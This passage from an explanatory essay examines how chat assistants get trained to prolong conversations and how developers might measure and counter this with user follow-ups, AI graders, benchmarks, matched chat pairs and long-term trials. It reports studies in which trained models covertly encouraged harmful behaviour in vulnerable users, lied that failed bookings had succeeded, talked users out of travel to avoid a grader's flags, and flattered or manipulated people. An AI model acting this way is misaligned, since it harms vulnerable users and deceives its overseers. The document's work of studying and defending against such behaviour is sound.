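It is less clear that simulated hindsight would work for a conversation about loneliness or suicide. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but it could still influence how a lonely user judges last night's chat by telling her how much good their talks do her. A simulator would also have to guess how she was the next morning, with no equivalent of a product list to consult. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with complex, long-term effects will need other forms of simulation. For emotional conversations, a developer would need to ask real people.

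### When the user's own judgement misleads

Real people can also give answers that reward capture. Suppose the user who says goodnight has come to depend on the assistant. The next day she rates the hook 0.9 because it made her feel wanted, and she would have rated a plain goodbye only 0.5. The hook now scores 1.00 and the goodbye scores 0.85, so training would teach the assistant to keep her up.

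More specific questions might help. A user may be glad that the assistant asked her to stay, yet answer yes to "Did you stay up later than you meant to?" or "Have you tried to cut down this month?" The developer could also ask how she is sleeping and whether she has seen friends, which she can answer without judging the assistant. The developer would need to check which answers predict how people are doing months later, because a user who is attached to the assistant may give answers that protect it whenever a questionnaire mentions it.

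Users may also miss the behaviour that the developer wants them to judge. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent of them flagged none of the scripted ones. Participants flagged 4 percent of the flattering messages and followed the chatbot's recommendation after 77 percent of those messages.

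The experiment suggests that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that nobody steered her, though it didn't include attempts to prolong a chat, and people may notice more when they look back the next day. In one group, a separate program watched the conversation and warned people when it detected manipulation. Those people followed the chatbot's steering 54 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people without any such help, but they were no better at flagging it. A developer should therefore measure what users do as well as what they report noticing.

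### Missing answers and private ones

The people whose judgement matters most may never give it. Suppose half of the at-risk users whose chats closed were all right the next day and would give 0.6, while the other half were doing terribly and would give 0. Their true average is 0.3, as in the table. If only the people who were all right reply, the developer sees an average of 0.6, and the score for closing rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Staying scores 0.95, so it still wins, but its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, and a little more bias would reverse the result.

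The interviews with 988 callers had this problem too. Statisticians can give more weight to replies from groups that seldom reply, but that helps only if the people in those groups who do reply resemble those who don't. For chats with signs of suicide risk, a developer should treat silence as missing information, never as a sign that things went well, and have clinicians review a sample of the transcripts.

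Asking users for their judgement can itself become a way of getting them back. A notification that reads "How are you feeling after last night?" and opens the app would increase return visits. A careful developer would ask permission to follow up during the chat, as crisis lines do before a follow-up call, and then email or text one question that the user can answer without opening the app.

The answers are also sensitive. Attaching a report of someone's state of mind to a transcript about suicide creates a record that could do serious harm if it leaked. Developers could collect follow-ups only from people who opt in, but lonely or frightened users might opt in less often than others. They could also run a small model on the user's own device that scores the conversation and sends back only a number. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their warning program on an openly available model partly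 so that it could run locally in this way. But the developer would then have no transcript to check when a score looked wrong.

### Training can find the users it works on

A 2024 experiment showed that even a few unusual users can affect a model trained on millions of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

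In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else properly.

We should expect this from the reward. If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would please 2 percent of users and displease 98 percent. Once it can use people's descriptions of themselves to tell the two groups apart, it can please both. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in the model whose training users included that 2 percent, probably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from the users it had learned to exploit.

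Training on users' next-day judgements could produce the same result. If most users dislike being held back at bedtime but a few dependent users love it, the assistant could learn to say a plain goodnight to most people and plead with those few to stay, and the average judgement would still look excellent. To catch this, a developer would have to compare what the assistant writes to people who confide in it every day with what it writes to everyone else.

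Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Checking whether an assistant can give a caring reason for its reply will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

This experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that feedback from real users can push a deployed model towards flattery. That flattery was widespread, and users noticed it within days. Targeted behaviour would be much harder to spot, since most users would never see it.

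### Graders that apply written principles

A developer can rely less on users' approval by having another AI model grade the replies against written principles, such as "Accept a goodbye unless there is a sign of danger." The grader reads the whole conversation, so it can reward the assistant for asking about a hint of suicide without waiting until the next day. It can also mark down a reply that tries to keep the user from leaving, even if the user loved it.

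Williams and colleagues tried a version of this, using a grader to remove conversations it considered harmful before the model trained on them. In one variant, the grader followed a written set of principles. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no variant clearly worked best. It also led to a subtler problem when the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Without the grader, the chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, whereas with it, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling, which the grader was less likely to flag.

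An assistant rewarded for longer chats might do something similar. If the grader penalizes "Please don't leave me", the assistant could learn to offer a fascinating fact each time the user says goodnight. Principles work better when the rest of the score doesn't reward what they forbid, so a developer should both add the grader and remove the reward for length.

AI graders also disagree about what counts as a hook. *EUDAIMONIA*, the test whose checklist appeared earlier, gave three of them the same replies and written criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 found engagement hooks in 49 percent of the replies, and GPT-5.4 found them in 79 percent. In a small check against human annotators, Claude agreed with them in 82.5 percent of comparisons on hooks and GPT-5.4 in 57.5 percent. Two people judging the same replies agreed on 19 out of 20, so the criteria seem clear enough to people.

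Rephrasing users' messages without changing their meaning also changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour the researchers tested. Some of those changes may have been correct, because the chatbots wrote new replies to the rephrased messages. But a model trained on a single grader's verdicts will learn that grader's quirks along with the principle. Using several graders, and sending the cases they disagree on to people, would cost more but teach the principle better.

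### Tests that count only one kind of mistake

Developers also need to test the finished assistant, and a test that only penalises prolonging conversations will favour an assistant that abandons people. If 20 of the 1,000 goodbyes in such a test came from users who had hinted at suicide, an assistant that said a plain goodbye to everyone would get a perfect score, while one that stopped to question those 20 users would score 98 percent. A company choosing by score would release the first assistant, even though it let all 20 users go without asking about their safety.

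The criteria for hooks in *EUDAIMONIA* come close to this. They count any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for, with no exemption for users in danger, so asking a woman about suicide after she has just said goodbye would count as a hook. The broader principle behind the test objects only to prolonging a conversation in ways that may undermine the user's welfare, so a sensible grader might still let the question pass. Writing the exception into the criteria would be safer.

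The test has real strengths. Its 969 opening messages come from real ChatGPT conversations, a third of them taken directly and the rest adapted. The researchers checked replies from 26 models for nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, invented personal details and hooks. Grok 3, from early 2025, failed 67 percent of the checks. Grok 4.7, from September 2026, failed 14 percent, the lowest rate of any model, while GPT-6 Astra failed 19 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 29 percent. The messages had been public since May 2026, so the September models might have trained on them, but those models ranked in the same order on longer conversations that the researchers had held back.

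A low failure rate doesn't show that a model notices when someone needs it to stay. GPT-5.5 failed 27 percent of the checks in *EUDAIMONIA*, slightly fewer than any Claude model tested. Yet in the test by Peart and colleagues, it almost never responded firmly enough to signs of distress spread through a conversation, while Claude Opus 5 usually did. *EUDAIMONIA* also provides little evidence about how models handle farewells, because it mostly scores replies to opening messages, which rarely include them.

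*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an older test of manipulative behaviour, has a "user retention" category that measures whether a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The category doesn't cover farewells, so a model could do well in it and still answer every goodbye with a teaser to keep the user talking. Across 14 models, 77 percent of replies to prompts in this category tried to create a sense of friendship, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke this behaviour, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe ordinary use or current assistants.

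A newer test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), counts both kinds of mistake by checking whether a model shows 460 helpful behaviours and avoids 349 harmful ones. In mental health, for example, it checks whether the model encourages healthy relationships with other people and avoids encouraging excessive engagement. An AI model plays the user for up to six turns and tries to make the tested model fail, and a second AI model judges the result.

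Ten current models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. In the psychological category the figures were 68.8 and 44.6 percent. The harmful behaviours may have been easier to provoke, so the gap doesn't prove that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm. But reporting the two figures separately makes it harder for a company to improve one by sacrificing the other. For example, an assistant that ended every chat at once would avoid excessive engagement but fail most of the checks for helpful behaviour.

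When outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the AI judge's in 83.3 percent of cases. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measured what models wrote to simulated users, so their test can't show whether any real person was better off.

### Pairs of chats that differ only in need

Even a test with both kinds of check can fail to show whether a model responds to need, because the checks use different conversations. A model might continue one conversation and end another for reasons unrelated to the user's safety, such as the topic. Developers can rule this out with matched pairs, in which two chats are identical, including the final goodbye, except that in one the user has said her family would be better off without her. The model passes only if it asks about suicide in that chat and says a plain goodbye in the other.

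An assistant can't pass by always doing the same thing. If it always closes, it fails the chat with the hint, and if it always asks, it fails the chat without it. Suppose it asks with probability r when the hint is present and f when it isn't, independently in each chat. It then passes the pair with probability r(1 − f). If it ignores the hint, r equals f, and its pass rate is at most 25 percent, which it reaches by asking at random half the time. A higher pass rate over many pairs shows that it is responding to the difference between the chats.

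Matched comparisons have already proved useful. Williams and colleagues showed their therapy model two users who differed only in character traits, and it gave harmful encouragement to the one it had learned to exploit. ImpactBench compares teenage and adult versions of each scenario. With teenagers, models supported independent reasoning less often and encouraged dependence more often.

Developers could use both ideas. Some pairs would add a sign of danger, which should change the reply. Others would add a sign that the user is easy to hold, such as a remark that the assistant is her only friend, and her goodnight should still get a plain goodbye. If the assistant becomes clingier with her than with the user who has friends, training has probably taught it to exploit her. (It might reasonably raise her isolation at another time, but not as she leaves for bed.)

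Pairs of chats can be used for training as well as testing, with a reward only when the assistant gets both chats right. But the assistant may learn just to spot a phrase. If every risky chat mentions the family being better off, it may miss the risk when a user says she has found a home for her cat. The writers of the pairs therefore need to vary the signs, spread them through long chats and include harmless remarks that sound alarming, such as "this tax form is killing me". Crisis workers should decide which remarks the assistant should ask about, and some pairs will have no agreed answer.

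A simulated user who replies freely may also stray from the planned goodbye. ImpactBench addresses this by fixing what the user must try to do at certain turns, but not the wording. Repeated runs of the same scenario differed in whether the user had covered the planned points 6.1 percent of the time with the fixed turns, compared with 18.9 percent without them. A test of farewells could fix the hint at turn two and the goodbye at turn six.

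Matched pairs work best for a single goodbye. They can't easily represent a man who has talked to an assistant every night for a year, because the harm lies in the pattern of conversations and the right reply depends on what else is in his life.

### Using return visits without rewarding habit

To study patterns over months, a company can use the records it already has of when people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta, proposes using the timing of those visits to separate value from impulse. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers suppose that a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. They assume that a session that only tempted her briefly raises her chance of returning, and that one that helped her has a weaker but longer-lasting effect.

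In their model, each past session adds this amount to the rate at which she returns t days later:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of value. Each α is the average number of extra visits that the session directly prompts, and each β is how quickly the pull fades. β₁ is larger than β₂, so the pull of impulse fades faster.

Suppose β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0.1. A chat full of teasers has an α₁ of 0.5 and an α₂ of 0.1, while a useful chat has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.5. Each prompts 0.6 extra visits on average, so counting returns can't distinguish them. But after one day the teaser chat adds 0.19 visits a day and the useful one adds 0.08. After a week the teaser chat adds 0.005 visits a day and the useful one adds 0.025, nearly five times as many.

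Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, one can recover the two kinds of pull from records of what people saw and when they returned. In their simulations, recommending content by its estimated value left users much better off than recommending it by engagement. Their idea would improve on targeting the number of daily users, which mostly rewards quick returns.

This method assumes that impulse fades faster than value, which isn't true when a user is dependent. In this model, someone who has opened a companion app every night for a year despite trying to stop would look like someone getting lasting value from it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and they tested the method only on synthetic data. It may suit an assistant people use for recipes and spreadsheets, but it would be a poor way to reward one they confide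 in.

Long-term retention can also give a company a selfish reason to shorten sessions. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user who loses interest during long use, so a platform can keep her for longer overall by suggesting breaks. The breaks may be good for her, but offering them doesn't show that the company would still do so if they lowered her use over the year.

### Keeping usage figures out of the decision

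A stricter approach is to keep usage data out of training and release decisions. The reward wouldn't count session length, further messages or return visits, and the people choosing between two versions of a model wouldn't see those figures until they had decided. This would have removed one argument for releasing the GPT-4o update, which was that its testers came back more often.

It wouldn't have removed the other one, which was that users preferred its replies. The rule blocks the most direct route to engagement capture, but several others remain. A company that hides its usage figures but trains on thumbs-up may still get an assistant that tries to keep users talking. Staff would also know from experience which kinds of reply do this.

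Companies also have legitimate uses for these figures. A sudden fall in messages may mean that the app is crashing, and engineers need to know how many computers to run. One compromise is to treat usage only as a warning. If a new version makes personal conversations longer or more frequent, the company has to find out why before releasing it, and can't count the increase in the new version's favour. A large fall in use by people who have mentioned suicide should prompt the same investigation, because the assistant may have started dismissing them.

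An outsider can't easily tell whether a company follows such a rule. Auditors could check by reading the list of reward signals and the documents behind each release, which would be much better evidence than a published promise not to optimise for time.

### Testing whether shorter chats help

A randomised holdout could show directly whether users would be better off if the assistant let them go sooner, which none of these methods does. The company would keep a randomly chosen group of users on one version of the assistant for several months while everyone else used another. The versions would differ only in how readily they end ordinary chats. One might finish its answers without offering to continue and let users leave whenever it was safe, while the other kept the company's current style. Both would respond to signs of danger in the same way, so that nobody lost a safeguard.

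Companies already run similar A/B tests, but usually measure use over days or weeks. A holdout would measure loneliness, sleep, time with other people and whether users felt they had spent longer chatting than they wanted. It would need to run for months, since attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was still growing after four weeks. None of the trials described earlier varied how readily the chatbot ended a chat.

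The main difficulty is the number of people a trial needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. In the earlier example, 2 percent of users lost half a standard deviation of well-being, so the average loss across all users was only 0.01 standard deviations. If the shorter chats prevented all of that loss, a trial of users in general would need about 157,000 people per group to detect this. A trial of only the affected 2 percent would need about 63 per group.

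A company with a billion users could run either trial, but the smaller one is far more practical if the company can identify the right people. It should choose them by how they used the assistant before the experiment began. If it chose heavy users afterwards, the shorter chats might already have turned some of them into light users, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The company also has to follow up with people who stop using the assistant, since usage records don't show whether they quit because they no longer needed it or because it let them down.

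If the people with shorter chats slept better and saw more of their friends, the company would have good reason to change the assistant for everyone. If isolated users became lonelier with shorter chats, the longer ones had been helping them, and a rule against long conversations would have done harm. The company could also check whether the version that users rated higher the next day was also the one that left them better off months later. If it wasn't, the next-day ratings would be another misleading proxy, and the company should stop training on them.
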